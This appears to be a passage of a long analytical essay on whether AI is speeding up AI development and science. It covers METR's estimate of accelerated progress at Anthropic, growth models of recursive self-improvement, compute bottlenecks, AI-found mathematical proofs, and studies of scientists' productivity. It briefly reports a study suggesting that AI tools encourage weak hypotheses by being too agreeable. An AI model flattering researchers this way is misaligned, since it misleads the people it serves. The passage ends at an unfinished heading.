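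METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR tried other assumptions about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

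METR also considered evidence that it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

*METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence about what caused the acceleration, and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled from 1 to 2, AI supplies 0.8 of the increase, and the rate without AI would be 1.2. AI would then be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (2/1.2).

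The AI is mostly helping people do research. METR understood that it could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

### Doubts about the doubling

When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case 1.9 could still be right for Anthropic. If the true figure is 1.4 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI is speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.3.

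The acceleration could also have been a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the results for public models alone could be read as one sudden improvement, with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, in an otherwise unchanged trend. But METR's scores for newer models that Anthropic used internally made a lasting change look more likely.

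In the spring, many people suspected that Anthropic had simply used far more computing power. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thought the most plausible explanation for Mythos was either this or a statistical fluke. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that progress might slow again with later models once spending on training returned to its trend. METR saw the internal figures and confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation.

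AI progress can also accelerate for reasons other than AI's own contribution to research. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. A discovery by human researchers can also raise the rate of progress for years. Epoch AI attributed an acceleration it detected across the industry to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

METR measured progress mainly on tasks that a computer or a language model can grade, so the doubling it found may not extend to work such as choosing a research direction. AI research could still speed itself up if automatic grading is enough to find better training methods.

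Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agreed with many of METR's conclusions, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to verify. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

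Anthropic's public statements about the speed-up from AI were more cautious than its private report, even though it was preparing to sell shares to the public and so might seem to have had a motive to exaggerate. Brinsa reports that in August Anthropic publicly described the speed-up as significant but below a factor of 2, while in the private report it put its central estimate just under 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

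### How much faster the researchers would have to work

If AI has doubled the rate of progress, it must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

Better models come from better methods and more computing power. Suppose each used to contribute half of the progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for overall progress to go twice as fast (0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2). Finding better methods takes researchers' time and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and the computing power available for experiments is unchanged, output rises with the square root of the researchers' speed, so they must work nine times as fast to find improvements three times as fast.

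| Overall speed-up from AI | Speed-up needed in finding better methods | Speed-up needed in researchers' work |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 1.7 | 2.4 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 |

Cotra's own estimate is that doubling the pace of progress would require researchers to become 4 to 9 times as productive, rising to perhaps 10 times by now because the easiest discoveries have already been made. This productivity gain would have to apply to everything researchers do, including reading, thinking and meetings. In the spring, Todd estimated that AI had made researchers about 1.6 times as productive, which he thought would make overall progress about 1.2 times as fast.

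Evidence on how much AI speeds up researchers is poor. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster, but they voted with emoji and METR gave the result little weight. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing. Staff also estimated a fourfold gain from Mythos, but Redwood Research called a fourfold speed-up across all their work very unlikely in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. METR's fixed-task pilot compared two models, so it doesn't measure how much AI speeds up researchers either.

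Counts of code give a lower estimate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers were contributing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that eight times as much code means researchers work more than twice as fast, if the code is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree with the analysis.

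A twofold or threefold speed-up would easily be consistent with the first row of the table. A forecaster who accepts the last row has to believe either that AI's help grew enormously between spring and autumn, or that research depends less on computing power than Cotra assumes in the calculation.

### When the loop sustains itself

Faster progress alone does not prove that AI research can keep speeding itself up. Suppose AI makes researchers four times as fast, then gives them no further speedup. Progress will speed up, then slow again as the remaining ideas get harder to find. For the acceleration to continue, each improvement must speed up research by more than the growing difficulty of finding the next one slows it down.

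Economists study this with an equation that Charles Jones developed for innovation in general:

d*A*/d*t* = *R*^λ · *A*^(1−β)

Here *A* is the efficiency of AI (how much a developer can achieve with a given amount of computing power), *R* is research effort, and d*A*/d*t* is the speed at which efficiency improves. For example, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computing power needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, on a basic measure fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

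The parameter λ measures how much extra effort speeds up research. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed of progress, while a lower value means researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The parameter β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of efficiency, *R*^λ / *A*^β, so each doubling of efficiency divides the growth rate by 2^β if research effort stays constant.

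Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* grows in proportion to *A*. The growth rate becomes *A*^(λ−β), which rises over time if λ/β is greater than 1. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. If λ is 1, each doubling takes about 15% less time than the last when β is 0.77 and about 35% more when β is 1.43. The table shows the consequences if the first doubling takes a year.

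| λ/β | β, if λ = 1 | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.77 | 10 months | 6 months | 3 months | 5.4 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 1.43 | 16 months | 3.3 years | 14.6 years | 54 years |

In the first row, the doubling time shrinks so quickly that the equation gives infinite efficiency in under seven years. Real AI would reach some physical limit first, but we can't work out that limit from the equation.

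A loop that fails this test could still bring years of very fast progress. Suppose β is 1.43, efficiency has been doubling every year, and automation suddenly raises research effort tenfold. Progress would be ten times as fast at first, then slow until it returned to its old rate after nearly eight doublings. Those doublings would take about three years instead of nearly eight. A λ/β below 1 would therefore rule out a runaway acceleration but not a large jump in capability.

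### Estimates of the loop's strength

Researchers can estimate λ/β from periods of steady progress, when it equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort (staff and chips combined) have both tripled each year. The ratio is then 1, on the border between acceleration and slowdown. As the table shows, other efficiency estimates they collect would change the ratio substantially. The last two columns are calculated using their assumption that research effort triples each year.

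| Growth in efficiency a year | What the estimate covers | λ/β | Change in each doubling time, if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | Initial training of the largest models | 0.83 | +15% |
| 3 times | Initial training | 1.0 | None |
| 3.5 times | All stages of development | 1.14 | −8% |
| 10 times | All stages of development | 2.1 | −30% |

The growth of research effort is also uncertain. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If effort is growing faster than the calculation assumes, each unit of effort is producing less than the calculation implies, and λ/β is lower.

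People still do much of the research, so Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how much a better model adds to research effort. They find that the loop would sustain itself if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate the current figure at about 9%, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. Over ten points, that compounds to a factor of about 2.4, short of the factor of 4 needed. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but appears to be getting stronger.

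The 9% figure is self-reported, and if engineers overestimate their gains as the programmers in METR's trial did, the feedback loop is even weaker than the figure implies. The figure is also an average over the period since coding agents appeared, so it could understate the effect of the models of late 2026. METR's assessment does not contradict the 9% figure, because AI can double the rate of progress without each improvement being enough to produce the next. Cotra notes that a simple extrapolation of METR's findings would bring superintelligence within a year, but this assumes that the acceleration keeps compounding, and a single doubling is not enough to establish that.

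*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds the odds about even. In the simple equation, enough weak researchers equal one brilliant researcher, so by that logic enough first-year computer science students could do the work of a leading AI scientist. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, which determines how many AI researchers the chips can run, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.

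AI research can keep speeding itself up only if AI efficiency and capability both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, a huge number of AI systems doing research will have to wait for people to finish the tasks that AI can't do. If only capability improves, the same limited number of systems will have to cover more and more tasks. Tadepalli calculates a return for each kind of improvement, with 1 as the threshold for a self-sustaining loop.

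| | Best estimate of return | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations. The estimate for capability comes from METR's time horizons, so it may be too high for research that is harder to specify than the tasks METR used. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of simulations, and uncertainty about how fast it is growing mattered more than all other sources of uncertainty combined. A self-sustaining loop occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, but in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. AI companies could narrow this range considerably by publishing how much computing power they use to train each model.

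### Whether computing power limits the loop

Tadepalli's calculation covers only the chips that run AI researchers. AI research also needs chips for experiments, because testing a new training method usually requires training a model with it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its R&D computing power in 2024 for final training runs, with the rest going to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model.

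If experiments are a bottleneck, AI researchers who have ideas a thousand times faster will spend most of their time waiting for chips. Suppose, as Cotra does, that research effort depends equally on labour and experimental computing power. With a fixed stock of chips, effort grows only with the square root of *A*, and the loop sustains itself only if λ/β is above 2. Only the highest of the four efficiency estimates in the table would meet this condition, and only barely. If labour and experiments are harder to substitute for each other than Cotra assumes, they form a weak link like the one between coding and review, and a fixed stock of chips caps research effort however many AI researchers there are.

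People who expect the loop to continue can answer that efficiency gains also let researchers run more experiments. If a method halves the computing power needed to train a given model, the same chips can run twice as many experiments of that size. But this helps only if small experiments remain informative. If researchers have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the ones they plan to release, the growing size of the experiments will cancel the savings. Cunningham and colleagues consider this unresolved, and describe as inconclusive the one attempt to measure how easily labour can replace experimental computing power.

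METR's interviews offer some evidence that labour was a bottleneck. According to Brinsa, one researcher said that coding up a single idea once took a day or more, so some experiments were not worth running, and that with AI the staff now test many more ideas. Testing more ideas is a real gain, but it also increases the demand for chips, so computing power could replace labour as the bottleneck. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details, so outsiders cannot tell whether this finding would hold if researchers became another ten times faster.

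The assumption of a fixed stock of chips also holds only over a short period. Over several years, better AI earns more revenue and attracts more investment, which pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that total AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year. This slower investment loop could sustain progress even if the research loop alone could not, though electricity, finance or the size of the economy may eventually limit it. A shortage of good training data could also hold models back.

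The loop may also stall because AI improves only some parts of the process. Tom's Hardware describes an Anthropic test of how much each new model can speed up training code. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast in April 2026. If code like this accounted for half the cost of developing a model, making it 52 times as fast would not quite double overall efficiency, because the other half would remain. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". For it to continue, AI would have to start improving the other half.

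### From better AI to a larger economy

A self-sustaining loop inside AI companies would not necessarily speed up the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help find better algorithms, from broad ones, which help produce everything else. AI could become superhuman at optimising code while a lack of suitable training data limited its performance in nursing or sales. They add that skill at easily checked tasks might eventually spread to harder ones.

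If broad capabilities do keep up, economic growth could accelerate, as in the explosive-growth models of Aghion, Jones and Jones. In an ordinary economy, investment in machines is limited by a shortage of workers to use them. Once machines can do every task, that limit disappears and output grows in proportion to the stock of machines. Suppose, for illustration, that $3 of machinery produces $1 of output a year, the economy invests 25% of its output, and 5% of the machinery wears out each year. The stock of machinery, and output with it, then grows by about 3% a year. If new ideas double what each machine produces, growth rises to about 12% a year, and if they double it again, to about 28%. The growth rate therefore rises with technology, and it rises faster still if machines also produce the ideas.

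This result depends on machines doing every task. Jones and Tonetti study the transition to full automation and conclude that it will accelerate growth, but only gradually, because the tasks people still do are weak links.

In a simple model of this limit, AI does its share of the tasks at no cost, the whole workforce moves to the remaining tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. Output can then rise to at most 1/*s*² times its original level, where *s* is the share of tasks that people still do.

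| Share of tasks people still do | Highest possible output, starting from 1 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 |
| 20% | 25 |
| 5% | 400 |

Output can become very large, but its growth depends on how fast people's share of the tasks shrinks. For output to grow by 2% a year from this source alone, that share has to fall by 1% a year. For output to grow by 30% a year, the share has to fall by about 12% a year, which would take it from half of all tasks to a twentieth in under 18 years. Once the tasks AI already does are free, even a thousandfold improvement in how well it does them adds nothing to output.

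People who expect rapid transformation think the share could fall that fast or faster. Past automation needed human engineers to design a machine for each new task. AI that can do research could design robots, write their software and plan the factories that build them, and the robots could then build more robots. In this view, the slow pace that Jones and Tonetti infer from history reflects a shortage of human engineers, which the loop would remove.

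Robots still take materials, energy and time to build. If a country started with one capable robot for every 100 workers and doubled the number each year, it would take nearly seven years to have one for each worker. People may also want other people to do some tasks, such as raising children or judging criminal trials, and the law will require people to do others. If these tasks are a small share of the total, they need not stop growth for a long time, since the ceiling at 5% is already 400 times the original output. The more important uncertainty for the next decade is how quickly AI can take over ordinary physical and social work, and evidence from inside AI companies is of little use for estimating that.

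### Calls to slow down

Developers can also choose to run the loop more slowly. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic said earlier in 2026 that it would slow down or pause only if rival laboratories verifiably did the same, because a halt by one company would merely change who leads. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the whole industry to improve AI more slowly.

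Amodei wrote that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". He also wanted outside evaluators to work inside the leading laboratories, and Chan and Huamani report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the idea. The growth models leave out a deliberate slowdown because they assume developers always try to increase research effort. A slowdown would reduce research effort, which is *R* in the equation for the loop. With λ at 1, halving *R* across the industry would at first halve the speed at which efficiency improves.

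## Judging whether science is being transformed

Most new drugs, materials and theorems come from outside AI companies, so a forecast about science has to cover research that those companies do not run. "Transformation" of that research could mean several things. If a chemist uses AI to find a molecule that kills a resistant bacterium, AI has helped solve a hard problem. If chemists then find ten such molecules a year instead of one, the field's output has risen. But patients do not benefit until doctors can prescribe one of them. Most of the work needed to extend lives comes after the first molecule is found, so that discovery alone does not justify a forecast of longer lives.

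### What AI has proved

AI has solved hard problems fastest in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It is the conjecture that all the function's zeros, apart from a well-understood set, lie on a single line (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

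The Riemann hypothesis limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from a standard formula's estimate. Up to a size *x*, the error is never much more than √*x* × ln *x*, and usually far less. For example, the formula gives about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that this estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million. Mathematicians have counted that far and found an error of only 38,000, but no count can cover every size.

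Three days later Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed them in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). A square grid of numbers with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below has determinant *ad* − *bc* and permanent *ad* + *bc*. Computers can find the determinant of a large grid quickly. VP ≠ VNP means that no method using only additions and multiplications can do the same for the permanent, because the number of operations needed grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

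AI agents have also checked old proofs. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of symmetry, as primes are of whole numbers, and mathematicians took about 15,000 pages to prove that their list of these groups is complete. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company Axiom Math announced that dozens of agents, directed by its staff, had produced a computer-checked version of the proof in 24 days. The agents found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. Their work gave mathematicians certainty about a theorem that was already known.

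*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes six months of results, including OpenAI's September solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, and 706 significant results that OpenAI released at once in October. The 706 results are better evidence than the Riemann proof that AI has raised the output of mathematics, because one proof could be a lucky match between a problem and a model.

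### How much people contributed

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account. Alpöge says he decided to combine two ideas that had worked together in a simpler setting, and steered the work to a matching setting for whole numbers. He says Claude then supplied dozens of steps that amazed him and "far outpaced me near the finish line". The final advance took about six weeks, from a related OpenAI result on 6 October to 16 November. As late as 12 August, Howlett (2026) reported in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that Claude could not prove the hypothesis, though it had made significant progress on a related problem.

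In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, the AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) argues that current AI could not have found the proof alone, pointing to months of guidance from an exceptionally talented mathematician. He may be right, but one successful collaboration cannot show what Claude would have done with a weaker partner or with none. This matters for forecasts because if every major proof needs someone like Alpöge, the supply of such people will limit the number of proofs, however many copies of Claude are running.

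Checking known results seems to require less of that talent from people. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes how dozens of agents, under one researcher, wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Anthropic published the proof in September. The agents had a human proof to follow, just as the agents that rewrote Bun had an old program to copy.

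### Why mathematics suits AI

Alpöge published his proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. His attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages (Romero 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). A referee reading ten pages a day would need 68 years. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland 2026) reports that one independent checking program checked the whole proof in 28 minutes.

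A valid proof might establish an easier statement that only resembles the intended one, so the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes several checks. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem matched the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Several separately written checkers accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved never to accept a false one. Claude also could not choose a convenient version of the hypothesis, because *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had already reported a formal statement of it.

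Automatic checking also helps AI find proofs by letting an agent try thousands of ideas and quickly discard the failures. Certainty matters too, because one wrong step can invalidate a long argument. If each step had a 99.9% chance of being right and nobody checked, an argument of 1,000 steps would be entirely correct only 37% of the time. Because Lean checks every step, many agents can build on one another's work without accumulating errors.

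However, a checker does not explain anything. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that a proof has to be something people can share, understand and learn from, and that AI's proofs fail this test. On their view, 17 million lines that nobody has understood are hardly mathematical progress.

That seems too strict. Mathematicians have written hundreds of papers and books on what would follow if the Riemann hypothesis were true, and those consequences now hold whether or not anyone understands the proof. Understanding can also come later. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that experts had made sense of an earlier AI proof of a weaker statement, and that one mathematician called its implications "staggering".

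The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has had little effect outside mathematics so far. Mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true, so anyone who needed it for a practical purpose could already rely on it.

### A drug that still has to pass its trials

Medicine has no equivalent of Lean. Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring. In September 2026 it announced that the first patient had received the drug in a Phase 3 trial, the large, late-stage trial that companies normally run before seeking approval. Insilico calls it the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well, which would mean late 2029 or 2030. Even if a better model suggested drugs sooner, doctors would still have to wait to see how patients' lungs respond.

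Time spent on trials and approval limits how much faster discovery can speed up drug development. Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, with five years for discovery and seven for trials and approval. If AI makes discovery ten times faster, discovery takes six months and the total falls to 7.5 years, which makes the whole process 1.6 times faster.

| Discovery | Trials and approval | Total | Speed-up |
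|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 7 years | 12 years | 1.0 |
| 6 months | 7 years | 7.5 years | 1.6 |
| No time at all | 7 years | 7 years | 1.7 |
| 6 months | 3.5 years | 4 years | 3.0 |

Even instant discovery adds little to the tenfold improvement. Halving the time for trials and approval as well would nearly double the speed-up.

A faster pipeline doesn't necessarily deliver more drugs, either. If companies start the same number of projects each year, patients get each drug 4.5 years sooner, but annual approvals rise only temporarily before returning to their old level. A lasting increase requires more drugs entering trials each year or a higher success rate. If AI chose candidates well enough to raise that rate from one in ten to two in ten, approvals would double even if every trial took as long as before. AI's effect on the success rate could therefore matter more than its effect on speed,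 and a single drug in Phase 3 provides almost no evidence about that rate.

### Scenarios for whole fields

Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), led by Johannes Hermle, Ben Jones and Lukas Althoff, extends this kind of reasoning to entire fields. It is the source of the scenarios in which research output doubles or increases fifteenfold.

The Anthropic team used a list of 7,262 research tasks in 34 disciplines, according to 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026). The team classified 207,049 research sessions with Claude and Claude Code from August and September 2026, and surveyed 528 researchers. A language model judged how well AI could do each task.

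One scenario assumes that researchers use today's AI for everything it can do. AI would then take over 27% to 52% of the hours in a research project, depending on the field, with a median of 38%. The other scenario assumes that AI does all the non-physical work.

A simple formula roughly reproduces the published results. Suppose every step of a project is necessary, AI does its share at no cost, and researchers move all their time to the rest. If people still have to do a share *h* of the original work, output rises to 1/*h* times its old level. The last column of the table gives the *h* calculated from each published gain.

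| Field | What AI does | Output, starting from 1 | Work left for people, by the simple formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | Everything it can do today | 2.02 | 50% |
| Computer science | Everything it can do today | 1.96 | 51% |
| Both | All nonphysical work | 15 to 16 | 6 to 7% |
| Chemistry and biology | All nonphysical work | 3 to 4 | 25 to 33% |

The figures for chemistry and biology come from EconoTimes. Small errors have large effects at the top of the range. If people still had to do 10% of the work in computer science instead of 6 or 7%, perhaps to check the results, output would rise tenfold rather than fifteenfold. The simple formula also ignores equipment, such as the chips that computer science experiments need.

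According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), the study presents these results as scenarios that depend on its assumptions, not as forecasts. The summary also reports that actual use differs from the scenarios. The fifth of tasks that AI does best made up two to four times as large a share of researchers' Claude use as of their working time. Researchers hardly used Claude for the bottom fifth, which includes most physical work.

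Researchers do not mainly use Claude where they think the need is greatest. Data analysis made up 33.7% of Claude sessions and 48.1% of Claude Code sessions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that scientists rated having ideas and gathering data as more important to their results. The sessions came only from personal accounts, so they exclude laboratories' use through institutional subscriptions.

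### Are scientists producing more?

Carollo and colleagues write that AI already appears to be speeding up research and development directly, citing the Navier–Stokes solution, the protein-structure model AlphaFold, and AI coding tools in AI research. These are real successes, but examples like these can't show how much the average scientist has gained.

A randomised trial provides better evidence for one group. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports that the company gave two months of Claude Code to 400 social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents. Over six months, they started 14% more empirical projects than a control group but did not submit or post more papers.

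Six months is a short time to finish a social-science paper, so the extra projects may still become extra papers. The trial also compared more AI use with less, because people in the control group used AI too. For example, 25% of them used it to clean data, compared with 34% of the group that got Claude Code. The effect of going from no AI to heavy use could therefore be well above 14%.

Anthropic also followed about 250 researchers who had adopted coding agents on their own. They produced more research than non-adopters, but that may be because energetic researchers are quicker to try new tools. The same doubt applies to the finding, cited in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), that researchers whose text shows signs of AI use post 36 to 60% more preprints a month, depending on the server.

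Scientists report larger gains than the trial found. The Google study (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026, in *AI in Science*) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, or about 15% of a 45-hour week. They said they put most of that time into more research. In an OpenAI survey of 251 academics who use ChatGPT, reported by the Chinese technology site 智东西, respondents estimated that AI made them about 1.9 times as efficient, and nearly half had trouble checking its output. The programmers in METR's trial misjudged even whether AI sped them up or slowed them down, so these estimates should be discounted heavily.

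Paper counts are also hard to interpret. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026) finds that most of the additional computer science papers from 2022 to 2025 came from additional authors, while output per author rose only modestly. AI may have drawn people into the field by making it fashionable and well funded, without making each researcher much more productive. The data also end before the AI agents of 2026, so they don't capture any effect those agents had.

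### Quality and range

Publishing more papers would be weak evidence of scientific progress if the papers were worse or covered the same topics. Tech Times' *AI Tools Boost Scientists' Output but Narrow Their Focus, Nature Study Finds* (2026) reports that, in a *Nature* study of 41 million papers, scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't but clustered around fewer topics. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* adds that the AI-assisted papers drew more citations but led to less follow-on engagement.

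One plausible reason is that AI works best where data are plentiful. If AI makes it easy to analyse a large public database of genomes, thousands of researchers may study that database and neglect a disease for which nobody has collected samples. Each researcher becomes more productive, but many will make similar findings, so total progress could rise far less than the number of papers.

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It analyses 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science and finds that the share of abstracts reporting only statistically significant results rose sharply after ChatGPT's release. The rise was especially sharp in medicine, where scientists are more willing to pursue hypotheses that AI suggests. AI may lead scientists to pursue weak ideas by being too encouraging, and it may also steer them to questions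 with large datasets, where significant results are naturally more common. The timing alone doesn't show that AI caused the rise, or which explanation is right.

Over the past century, the number of scientific publications has grown enormously, while measures of breakthroughs have stayed flat. Kapoor and Narayanan call this the "production-progress gap", and *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) argues that AI is likely to widen it. If writing and analysis were never what held science back, doing them faster mostly gives other scientists more papers to read.

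### Can AI speed up the experiments?

People who expect rapid transformation reply that AI could go beyond desk work by designing better experiments, replacing some with simulations and controlling robots that do the rest. Anthropic has announced its own drug discovery programme for neglected diseases, and R&D World lists Amgen and Moderna among the early users of Anthropic's laboratory product, Claude Science. Research on "AI scientists", systems meant to carry out research themselves, is also growing quickly. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) finds that such research made up about 0.06% of papers in chemistry and materials science in 2025, up from 0.01% through 2024. The paper also questions whether these systems reason as scientists do.

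Simulation can replace experiment only where scientists already know the underlying rules well enough. A chemist can calculate some properties of a small molecule without making it. But nobody has equations that predict how a new drug will affect a 70-year-old with lung disease and two other prescriptions, and scientists would need to test a model's predictions of this on patients.

Automation raises the number of experiments more than it shortens each one. A robot laboratory can grow a thousand cell cultures at once and work through the night, but it can't make the cells divide faster. Running more experiments at once is enough for some problems. A search through a million candidate materials goes a thousand times faster with a thousand instruments, although it costs a great deal more. But extra instruments don't help someone who needs to know how a material ages over ten years.

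So far, lab work seems to be one of the limits on how much AI speeds up science. Hall (2026) reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI helps scientists less with lab work than with other research tasks. Codreanu and colleagues found that scientists have a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and more AI output to verify. AI could ease the backlog if it could predict which hypotheses are most likely to be right.

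Scientists also still largely choose their own research questions. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. When exploring a broad direction, they often asked AI what to investigate, but for a specific research question they typically supplied the idea and had AI refine or evaluate it. Of those who answered a survey, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but scientists who signed up for ChatGPT are not a neutral sample.

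A physicist's experience suggests that choosing a worthwhile question can be harder for AI than answering it. In *Claude-shaped science*, Schwartz (2026) describes working with Claude to build a toolkit for exact calculations. Claude then connected the toolkit to problems in ecology, population genetics and about a dozen other fields. At first, many of the connections were correct but not particularly interesting, and Schwartz had to bring in experts from those fields to steer the work toward questions they cared about.

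### What the proofs predict for other fields

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky takes the Riemann proof as a warning. In remarks Mowshowitz quotes, he expects its methods to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI. Williams suggests, by contrast, that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

There is some evidence that the skill extends beyond proofs. Matt von Hippel, a former theoretical physicist, challenged AI companies to carry out an extremely long calculation about particle collisions in a simplified theory. He chose it because physicists knew in principle how to do it, so success would not depend on a new idea. *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026) reports that Claude completed the calculation within a month. But this task is still close to mathematics, because it poses a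 precise question and doesn't require a laboratory.

AI's record is weaker on less precise work. In Epoch AI's November test, none of six recent models met the employee standard on any task, even though the tasks needed no laboratory. So physical work is not the only obstacle outside mathematics. A model also has to identify which results matter and when an experiment has gone wrong, and no program can yet check those judgments as reliably as Lean checks a proof.

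The proofs are most informative about fields that, like mathematics, have clearly stated goals and fast, trustworthy ways to check results. Parts of chip design and algorithm research have both, and success there could fund more ambitious work. Other fields could develop them. If biologists found a blood test that reliably predicted within a month whether a drug would slow lung scarring, AI could learn from thousands of quick results instead of a few slow ones. But biologists would first have to follow patients for years to show that the test predicted their outcomes.

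## Checking forecasts against what has happened

Most forecasts of rapid transformation are for 2027, 2030 or later. Readers can check them early, because a forecast for 2030 usually implies something about 2026.

### How to score an unfinished forecast

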